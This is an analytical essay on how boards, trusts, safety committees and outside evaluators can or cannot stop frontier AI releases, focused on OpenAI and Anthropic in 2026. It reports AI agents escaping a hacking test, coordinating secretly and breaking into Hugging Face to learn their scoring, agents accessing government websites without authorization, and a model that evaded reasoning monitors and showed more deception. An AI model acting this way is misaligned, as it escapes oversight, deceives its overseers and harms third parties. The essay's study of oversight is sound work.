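Meta appears to accept much of its Oversight Board's advice. By late 2025 the board had made more than 300 recommendations, and it counted about three quarters of them as implemented or in progress. That figure includes partial changes and work that Meta said it was already doing, and it counts small clarifications and major reforms equally. It also leaves out decisions on which Meta never asked for advice.

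In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. It did not put the changes to its Oversight Board first. In April the board criticized Meta for acting hastily and for not disclosing whether it had studied the effects on human rights. It recommended that Meta assess the changes and report on them regularly. Later that year Meta did ask the board for advice on a narrower question, how to decide which countries to leave out if it expanded the user-written notes that were replacing fact-checks.

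The trust therefore protected the board's independence but did not give it a role in Meta's biggest decisions. Although the board could rule against Meta on any post it reviewed, Meta could still rewrite the rules the board applied.

### Boards that get less attention

Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight worked with a board that reviewed algorithms. Five of those boards, all in health care or finance, could decide whether a project went ahead, but the only board at a technology company could not.

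Thirteen of the 17 described a tension between responsible AI and profit, and seven said people saw review as costing money because it slowed development. Six said support from leaders was important for success, and three of those six considered it the most important factor. Ten mentioned fitting review into the organization's existing procedures. This may explain why banks and hospitals, which were already used to managing risk under regulation, gave their boards more power.

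Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective forms of internal oversight. Their evidence is fairly weak, because they collected opinions and didn't compare the outcomes of projects with and without a board. Nobody they interviewed had a clear measure of success. One person at a financial company used the absence of public failures, which could equally mean the board was lucky. They also chose a small, deliberately varied sample and spoke mostly to technical staff, who may not know how executives make decisions. They finished the interviews in September 2023, before many organizations had much experience with generative AI.

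### Are these boards just for show?

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for boards that make a company look responsible while it carries on as before. The charge seems fair for Axon's second council, which gave outsiders little evidence that it did anything. It doesn't fit DeepMind's reviewers well, because a company that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to pay people to publish its security flaws. Huppert thought that general suspicion of such boards hurt his panel, because journalists assumed its criticisms hinted at something worse.

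A company's motives for creating a review board matter less than what the board changes, and a board that began as publicity may still improve products. Axon kept face recognition off its cameras for six years, DeepMind changed its app, and Meta revised many of its rules. In terms of the override model, though, the companies probably gave up little by complying in most of these cases. Face recognition, for example, wasn't yet good enough to be an attractive product for Axon. When executives badly wanted something, such as Axon's school drones or Meta's new speech rules, they went ahead without the board.

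This contrast may be exaggerated, because a public quarrel gets more attention than a project a company quietly drops. Axon's board and Microsoft's reviewers may have stopped expensive plans that nobody disclosed.

A company that uses its review board for publicity gives the members some leverage, because they can resign in public. They can resign only once, and the company may then pick more agreeable successors, as Axon seems to have done. The threat of resignation would be more useful if members told the company in advance which decisions would make them leave.

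## Can OpenAI's safety committee stop a release?

In 2023 OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, a power that no company review board in the previous section had. A nonprofit controlled the business, and the nonprofit's directors had a duty to its charitable mission, not to investors. On Friday, November 17, they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". By the following Wednesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

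The pressure on the board came from Microsoft and OpenAI's employees, whom the company couldn't run without, so Altman's allies didn't need to challenge the board's legal right to fire him. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computers, offered jobs to Altman and to colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Many were loyal to Altman, and many also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and the deal was unlikely to survive without him. Even Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had fired him, signed the employees' letter.

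The board also weakened its own case. It never gave employees a reason for its decision that they could weigh against what they stood to lose, and it appointed two interim chief executives in three days. In the override model, a developer considers what it would lose by ignoring its overseer. Here the board, as overseer, had more to lose, because standing firm might have left it in charge of a company with almost no staff.

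Altman's dismissal mainly shows that firing the chief executive is a poor way to enforce safety. It is weaker evidence about whether a board could stop a release. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Even on her account, the board was not trying to hold back a particular model. A month's delay to one product would have hurt employees much less than losing Altman, so it probably wouldn't have caused the same revolt.

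### What the committee can do

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Sutskever and another senior safety researcher, Jan Leike, had just resigned, and Leike had complained that safety was losing out to "shiny products", as PBS reported. At first the committee only made recommendations, and Altman was a member. He left the committee that September, according to Engadget, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

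OpenAI said that its leadership would brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and that the committee, along with the full board, would have the "authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed".

Only OpenAI's own promise backed that authority until October 2025, when the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have challenged the change in court, and OpenAI accepted conditions to avoid this. According to the news agency UNB's summary of the agreements, safety and security decisions must take precedence over financial interests, and Kolter has "full observation rights" at board meetings.

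Delaware's terms also let the committee require safeguards, including "halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This power is close to a veto, and it covers more than catastrophic risks. In an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's concerns included the whole range of safety and security issues, including harm to users' mental health. He declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

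However, a release doesn't need the safety committee's approval. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership decides after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are employees. The group can find that a model has or hasn't reached a danger threshold, or ask for more investigation. The safety committee oversees this process and can demand information, and the board can reverse leadership's decision. If the committee says nothing, the decision stands, whereas under the model charter described earlier, silence would block the release.

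The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly discloses the change. The committee's right to be stricter than the framework could matter most in that situation, when the company would be under the greatest pressure to launch.

### Who chooses the members

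The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The Foundation's board chooses its own new directors and decides which directors sit on the committee. Under Delaware's ordinary rules, a board can also change the membership of a committee it created. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors.

The Foundation's board and the company's board consist largely of the same people, so the two bodies are less separate than they appear. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Altman. The attorneys general's terms require the committee's chair to stay off the company's board, and they gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who don't sit on it. The Foundation also owns a large stake in the company, worth about $130 billion at the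 time of the restructuring, so ordering a long delay to an important model could reduce the Foundation's own wealth.

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. He can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote. He kept his government post as an adviser, but recuses himself in that role from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

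A company that wanted only compliant reviewers would be unlikely to pick Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he doesn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His subjective estimate of the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control was 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. His appointment should make the committee better at recognizing danger, though he has only one vote.

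Christiano also wrote that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's performance in 2026 is hard to judge by that standard.

### From the break-in to the release of Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI found that AI agents had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into parts of Hugging Face. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Fortune (2026), a key role was also played by an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated.

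OpenAI then slowed its own research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. The company held back its largest planned training run for more than two weeks. It acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on the uses it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

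On August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the hacking ability of another model, Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), along with a pause in internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily, so the government doesn't seem to have ordered it.

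On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating but said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra only two days later, four weeks after the first warning, and limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI had some good evidence for going ahead. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also set traps modeled on the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model would attack the surrounding computers instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests run without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

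Other results were less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors read the model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but Astra had more control over that reasoning and was less likely to reveal anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures didn't prove the model reliable in other settings, and clarified how the trap test related to Astra's training.

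A careful committee could have approved Astra on this evidence or asked for more time to study the monitoring problem. It would have needed the caveats about the tests before the launch rather than six days after it.

### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and, in some cases, accessed government websites without authorization. On September 28, it announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson (2026) reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the company had planned to release the model in October, but that it had done poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models.

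No public record shows who made this decision or whether the Safety and Security Committee asked for any of the year's delays. OpenAI's announcements of August 7, August 18 and September 1 don't mention the committee. Neither does the Associated Press report on GPT-6.1 Astra, which attributes the concerns to the company's researchers and quotes its head of safety systems.

The committee may still have mattered. It could have asked for a delay in private, or staff, like the product teams at the hypothetical Company B, could have held the model back because they expected the committee to object. But other explanations are plausible too. The framework already required safeguards while a Critical model was being developed, and OpenAI's leaders had just seen what weak safeguards could lead to.

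Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra also probably hurt OpenAI less than most delays would. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks, so OpenAI already had a new flagship product to sell. Its rivals were also talking about slowing down. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), all the frontier companies had signed a letter about "pacing" development, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. In terms of the override model, OpenAI had little to lose by complying and likely a lot to lose from another scandal. Even a company with no committee might have waited. A harder test would be a model that OpenAI needed to catch up with a competitor.

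Outside experts welcomed the decision but disliked how OpenAI had made it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process, and that outsiders needed a way to find out how the company made them. Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argued that a private company shouldn't be responsible for it. OpenAI has a committee that can halt releases, a power two attorneys general secured in writing, yet the decision still looked to these critics like management's alone. OpenAI could answer part of their complaint by publishing one sentence with each major release, stating whether the committee reviewed the model and whether it asked for changes.

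The delay was short. Customers who expected a better Astra in October got one two and a half to seven weeks late, on November 17, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) compares the new Astra with GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra never came out. It also lists prices for a GPT-6.1 Sol, so OpenAI apparently held back only the larger 6.1 model.

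### Why a check at release comes too late

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal OpenAI test. A committee that blocked every dangerous release would not have prevented the attack, because at least one of the models involved had never been considered for release. Most of OpenAI's safety decisions in the following months were also not about whether to release a model.

| 2026 | Decision | Covered by a check at public release? |
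|---|---|---|
| July–August | Pause some training for two weeks | No |
| August 7 | Pause Astra work that broke new security rules | No |
| August 28 | Restart a large training run | No |
| September 3 | Release GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
| Late September | Pause training of the most advanced models | No |
| September 28 | Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes |
| November 17 | Release GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes |

A model can do harm before release because developers train and test it by letting it act. To learn whether a model can hack, a company has to give it tools and targets, often with its normal safeguards off. Training also rewards the model for getting results, which may teach it to get around restrictions. Developers run unfinished versions on their own systems, sometimes thousands of copies at once, before customers get the finished model with its safeguards in place. After testing, OpenAI said the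 safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, the model was more dangerous inside the company than it would have been if customers had been using it.

A company could also keep using a model internally while holding back its release. In its report on GPT-6.1 Astra, the Associated Press doesn't say whether OpenAI's own staff could keep using the model.

OpenAI has since added checks at earlier stages. Before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, it had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use. The company also monitors its most capable models when they use tools during training and testing. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds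 about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

Employees control these checks, and in an emergency they have to, because directors with other jobs can't respond within half an hour. But a restart is less urgent than a pause. OpenAI's largest frontier run was on hold for weeks before the company restarted it on August 28, long enough for a committee to read the new security rules and question the people who wrote them. A sensible rule would let any safety team pause a training run but require the committee's approval to restart one after a serious incident. Idle computers are expensive, so the committee would need a short deadline.

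Delaware's terms may already allow the committee to halt a training run. They give it oversight of how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, and its power to require safeguards could reasonably extend to training. However, they explicitly provide only for halting a release, so OpenAI could argue that the committee has no authority over a training run. The committee also relies heavily on briefings from leadership to learn about problems during training, although the four outside groups that OpenAI agreed in November to let work inside the company may give it another source.

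### The well-being advisers and adult mode

OpenAI has another group of advisers with much less power. In October 2025 it announced a council of eight experts on well-being and AI to advise it on subjects such as how chatbots affect mental health. The company kept responsibility for all decisions. On the same day, Altman said ChatGPT would soon allow erotica for adults who had verified their age.

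The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that the advisers had unanimously opposed this "adult mode" at a January meeting. They worried that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get access. According to the *Journal*, OpenAI's age-estimation system had at one stage classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. OpenAI had postponed the feature but still intended to launch it. Later in March it shelved the plan indefinitely, and the *Financial Times* reported that some staff and investors had also raised concerns.

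The advisers probably had some influence, but OpenAI didn't drop the feature until about two months after they objected in January. By then the objection had recently become public, and OpenAI was cutting other consumer projects to concentrate on coding and business products. The press coverage may have made the advice harder to ignore, as a formal right to publish would have done earlier. The Safety and Security Committee could have intervened too, since Kolter counts mental health among its concerns, but there is no public account of whether it did.

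### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards," 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after the state sued.

The lawsuit concerns what happened during testing, which a check at release misses. If California wins, developers will have a stronger financial reason to control models before anyone outside the company uses them, and a committee's warnings about a training run will be harder to ignore. But a court case comes after the harm and could take years. OpenAI may also argue that it couldn't have foreseen how the agents would behave. The engineers who saw agents reaching the internet in May are likely to be important witnesses on that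 point.

The case could also produce evidence about the committee. If it gets far enough for the two sides to exchange documents, California can ask what OpenAI's leaders told the committee between May and July, and what the committee told them to do.

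## Can Anthropic's trust stop a release?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, which develops Claude, has no general power to hold back a model, but it can choose and dismiss most of the directors who oversee the people making that decision. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release but can't choose the company's directors.

Anthropic's trust has places for five trustees, who own no stock in the company. When Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. At first the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). Since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of seven (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

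This right comes from a single Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling stock to the public, the share has no economic value, no vote on ordinary shareholder business, and no expiry date.

### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's stock began trading on November 19, 2026. The company now has five classes of stock, which divide control mainly between the trust and the seven co-founders.

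| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects four of seven directors |
| F | The co-founders, jointly | 50.1% of general votes, which elect the other three directors |
| A | Public investors, and the co-founders individually | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

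Lichtenberg (2026) describes the founders' share in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The founders' 50.1 percent doesn't let them elect the trust's four directors. But Zinner reports that one of those four seats needs an additional approval. Without it, the trust could fill only three seats, the same number as the founders, and would lose its majority. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

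It has always been possible to change the trust without the trustees' consent. In 2023 Anthropic called the arrangement experimental and included a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders alter the trust's powers this way. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) looked at the company's charter just before the listing and found no such route. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. Any way to dismantle the trust, loops inferred, must be in the trust agreement, which was secret until Anthropic published it with its October filing.

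The listing seems to have moved the power to overrule the trust from investors to the founders and employees. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, but neither can vote those shares on general matters. If the trust lost its share, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

### Who decides on a release

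Anthropic states in its filing that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The filing is less clear about who makes the final decision about a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

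Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate and whether its plans can go ahead (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee this work. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both of them to the board, though in Liddell's case this is an inference.

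The trust has a direct say in one situation, when Anthropic justifies a release mainly by arguing that other companies' AI systems already pose similar risks and its own would add relatively little. If a Risk Report, the company's assessment of its models' dangers, relies heavily on this argument, both the board and the trust must approve it. This rule applies when a company is most likely to rationalize a release. It is stricter than OpenAI's framework, which allows a similar exception if the company discloses it publicly.

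Still, this is much weaker than a veto over releases. The trustees approve a report rather than a particular launch, and they have no vote if Anthropic argues that its model is safe in absolute terms. Managers write the report, so they can influence how heavily it appears to rely on the comparison with rivals. Sharma also asks who ensures that the company gets the approvals before it proceeds. The rule is also part of a company policy, which is easier to change than a corporate charter.

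Some accounts give the trust more power than this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes it as able to block important decisions under undisclosed terms. The article appeared four days before Anthropic published the agreement. The *Journal* may have been referring partly to the trust's right to consent to some changes to its own share, but that is very different from being able to block a product.

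### A disputed launch

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a new model in four days. The safety staff want another month of tests, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer think the existing ones are good enough.

The trustees might not hear about the disagreement in time. Under the charter that loops examined, the company had to notify them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. An ordinary launch to customers doesn't obviously count. The trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially about the risks of AI, so they would probably learn of a serious dispute from an executive or a director. METR, whose staff now work inside Anthropic, might raise it too, but much of the trustees' information would come from the people whose decision they were questioning.

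Once they knew, the trustees could urge the chief executive to wait, and they could ask the directors they elected to call a board meeting. If the case for release relied heavily on the comparison with rivals, they could also refuse to approve the Risk Report. Otherwise they would need the board to act.

The board supervises management, so a majority of directors could presumably order a delay. If the three directors elected by the founders' votes backed the launch, all four of the trust's directors would have to oppose it. Say that each has a 0.8 chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that all four oppose it is then

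0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

The real chance would probably be higher, because directors who discuss the evidence tend to reach the same view. But one doubtful director could still let the launch go ahead.

The trust can remove a director who won't act, perhaps quickly, since nobody else votes its share. But if it didn't replace the directors it removed, it would lose its majority on the board. With one of the trust's four seats empty, the board would be split three to three, and before the listing the chief executive broke ties. With two empty, the other three directors would have a majority.

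So the trust would need replacements ready, and its record isn't encouraging. Jay Kreps, a software executive and one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on October 7. The trust could move faster in an emergency, for example by keeping a list of candidates who had already agreed to serve, but new directors would still need time to understand the dispute. By the time they could vote, customers would probably have had the model for weeks. The new board could restrict or withdraw it, but couldn't undo harm the model had already caused.

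The trust's directors could go further and try to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but had to reinstate him after the staff sided with him. Anthropic's employees might be more willing to support a dismissal over safety. But Amodei and the other co-founders would still control 50.1 percent of the general vote, and so three seats on the board, an advantage Altman lacked.

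The trust's power is therefore better suited to influencing later launches, because Anthropic may anticipate how the trust would react, as in the hypothetical case of Company B. But there is no public record of the trust changing a deployment, so there is no direct evidence that this happens.

### Could Anthropic afford to wait?

Sharma suggests that companies calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Zinner's figures allow a rough calculation for Anthropic. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of the company's contractual commitments, nearly all for computing, falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. If spread evenly, these payments would come to about $17 billion over 90 days. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its stock sale, so it could make them during a delay even if its older models earned nothing.

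Falling behind rivals would probably hurt Anthropic more than unpaid bills. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own research, and that it won't slow down unless the whole industry slows down together. In the override model, this raises K, the cost of complying. Executives could also make a serious argument to the trustees that a delay might make the world less safe by handing the lead to a less careful company. The trustees would have to judge whether that was true or just a convenient argument for the company.

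### How independent are the trustees?

The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. This makes it harder for the company to install compliant trustees. But the founders helped select the first trustees, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Terms last only one year and can be renewed without limit. This is less of a concern if the other trustees, rather than the company, decide on renewals.

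The trustees also own no equity, so they don't have a financial stake in a launch comparable to the co-founders'. Each co-founder owns roughly 240 million ordinary shares, which were worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but the remainder would still be a large fortune.

A trustee can still want something from the company, such as a job. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026 and left that August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, and Anthropic may have hired him because it came to know him and was impressed. But other trustees now know that the role can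 lead to a senior job at the company, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. The model charter described earlier would have made him wait two years before taking the job.

Vacancies have also weakened the trust. After Cuéllar left, it had only three trustees until October, when Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, filled one of the two empty seats. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains from the original five trustees. Paul Christiano, another of the original five, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

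The trust was also slow to use its power over the board. It elected its first director, Kreps, in May 2024, about a year after Anthropic created the trust's special share. It gained the right to a fourth seat in February 2026 and elected Narasimhan to it in mid-April, but Kreps resigned the next month. By early October, the trust's directors had made up a majority of the board for less than seven weeks in total. Anthropic hadn't broken its promise, since its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* had allowed up to four years for the trust to get its majority. But if the trustees had been seriously worried about an upcoming release, they would probably have filled the empty seat sooner.

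None of the four current trustees made a career in AI research. Shah runs a global health organization, Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Bernanke is an economist, and Stubbs is an astrophysicist. Mowshowitz considers the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees may find it hard to tell whether a safety test was any good, though they could make up for this by hiring their own technical staff. Choosing trustees from outside AI research does avoid the financial conflicts that are common among AI experts.

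### Is the trust powerless?

The best-known criticism of the trust came from Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he argued in 2024 that stockholders might be able to strip the trust of its powers if it did anything they disliked, and that the threat alone could deter the trustees from opposing them. Anthropic had not disclosed how large a supermajority stockholders would need to remove those powers. Stein-Perlman thought that publishing the terms would do the company very little harm unless they were embarrassing, so he took its silence as a bad sign.

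Anthropic defended the failsafe mainly by arguing that nobody had tried such a structure before, so there had to be a way to fix mistakes. It also said that the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Both points are reasonable, since a badly designed trust that nobody could change might do a lot of damage. Neither addressed the complaint about secrecy, which lasted until Anthropic filed the trust agreement in October 2026.

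The listing largely resolves Stein-Perlman's worry about outside investors, because public shareholders can't outvote the founders and the largest corporate investors have no general vote. But if Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees now pose a similar threat. The arrangement protects the trust well when investors want a release and the founders don't, but much less when the founders want it themselves. The second kind of dispute is more likely, because Dario Amodei runs the company. Anthropic answers that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, but an outside check is meant to work even if they aren't.

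A broader reason for doubt comes from Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, who argued in earlier work with Lucian Bebchuk that executives who promise to serve society have little incentive to do so at shareholders' expense, because their pay and jobs depend on shareholders. He discussed Anthropic with Frazier in a November podcast, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), including what might sustain safety commitments when they conflict with profit. Anthropic's founders depend less on shareholders for their jobs, since ordinary shareholders can't fire them. But the founders still own a great deal of stock, employees may too, and the company will need investors again if it has to raise more money.

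Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but the legal duty attached to this status adds little pressure. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) cites experts who say the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its success. Delaware law lets an investor with $2 million of a listed company's stock sue over this duty, but courts give directors broad discretion.

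Enforcing the trust agreement is harder still for an outsider. According to Sharma, investors can sue only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares continuously for a year, and they must keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, with about a third of the stock non-voting, the stake would be worth roughly $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' group can also enforce the agreement, but customers and the public can't. OpenAI's committee is in a stronger position on enforcement because two state attorneys general wrote its powers into their agreements with the company.

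Although the agreement is published, there is no public record of what the trustees advise, how they vote on Risk Reports, or whether they have ever asked for a launch to change. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with commentary from the trust. Future editions could list each Risk Report that the trustees had to approve, the date they received it, and any changes they required.

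## What can outside evaluators and auditors do without a veto?

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust both get much of their information from the executives they oversee. Outside evaluators can be another source. They can't stop a release, so their influence depends on what the developer shows them, what they can publish, and whether anyone with more power acts on their findings.

### Testing, checking and auditing

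People use "evaluator", "assessor" and "auditor" loosely for three different jobs.

Evaluators test what a model can do, such as break into a network, and how it behaves, such as whether it deceives its testers. Until recently, outside evaluators often got only the finished model, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development.

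Checking a safety claim means judging whether the evidence supports what a company says about its model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test. A safety case combines such claims into one argument that the company is managing a risk adequately, and states what risk remains. Someone checking a claim may not need to run tests, but does need to see the results that the company would rather leave out.

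Auditors check whether a company follows its own procedures, for example whether staff ran every required test before a launch. To do this, they need logs, internal messages and interviews more than access to the model. A company with poor procedures can pass an audit and still release a dangerous model.

### Internal audit

Many large companies also have internal auditors, who report to the board instead of the managers whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI developers could use them. They are usually employees, although a company can hire an outside firm for some or all of the work. In principle, internal auditors have unrestricted access all year, which few outside evaluators get.

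Gomez and colleagues describe audits at three levels. Audits of a model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date quickly as people find new ways around its safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems check things like who can use unreleased models and whether monitoring works. Audits of governance, which examine who can approve a release or override an objection, are the cheapest and stay valid longest. For instance, an auditor could have discovered Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India by comparing launch dates with the safety board's approvals.

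In late 2025, there was little evidence that outside checks on frontier developers covered governance or compliance with safety frameworks. Internal auditors could fill that gap, but they may struggle to stay independent in a company dominated by its founders. They also usually report in private, so their findings help the public only if the board acts on them. Gomez and colleagues favor having a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists.

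### The terms of access in autumn 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such evaluators and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. METR has six people at Anthropic, using the company's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI named four groups that would work inside the company in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

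| Evaluator | Developer | Task | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess the risks of the company's models and practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers | Limits on publishing what employees say |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
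| Transluce | OpenAI | Check the company's own tests for deception and similar behavior | No publishing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study models' inner workings to help monitor and debug training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

**Scope.** METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest, and Anthropic's other evaluators get less. Each of OpenAI's assessors has a defined task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends.

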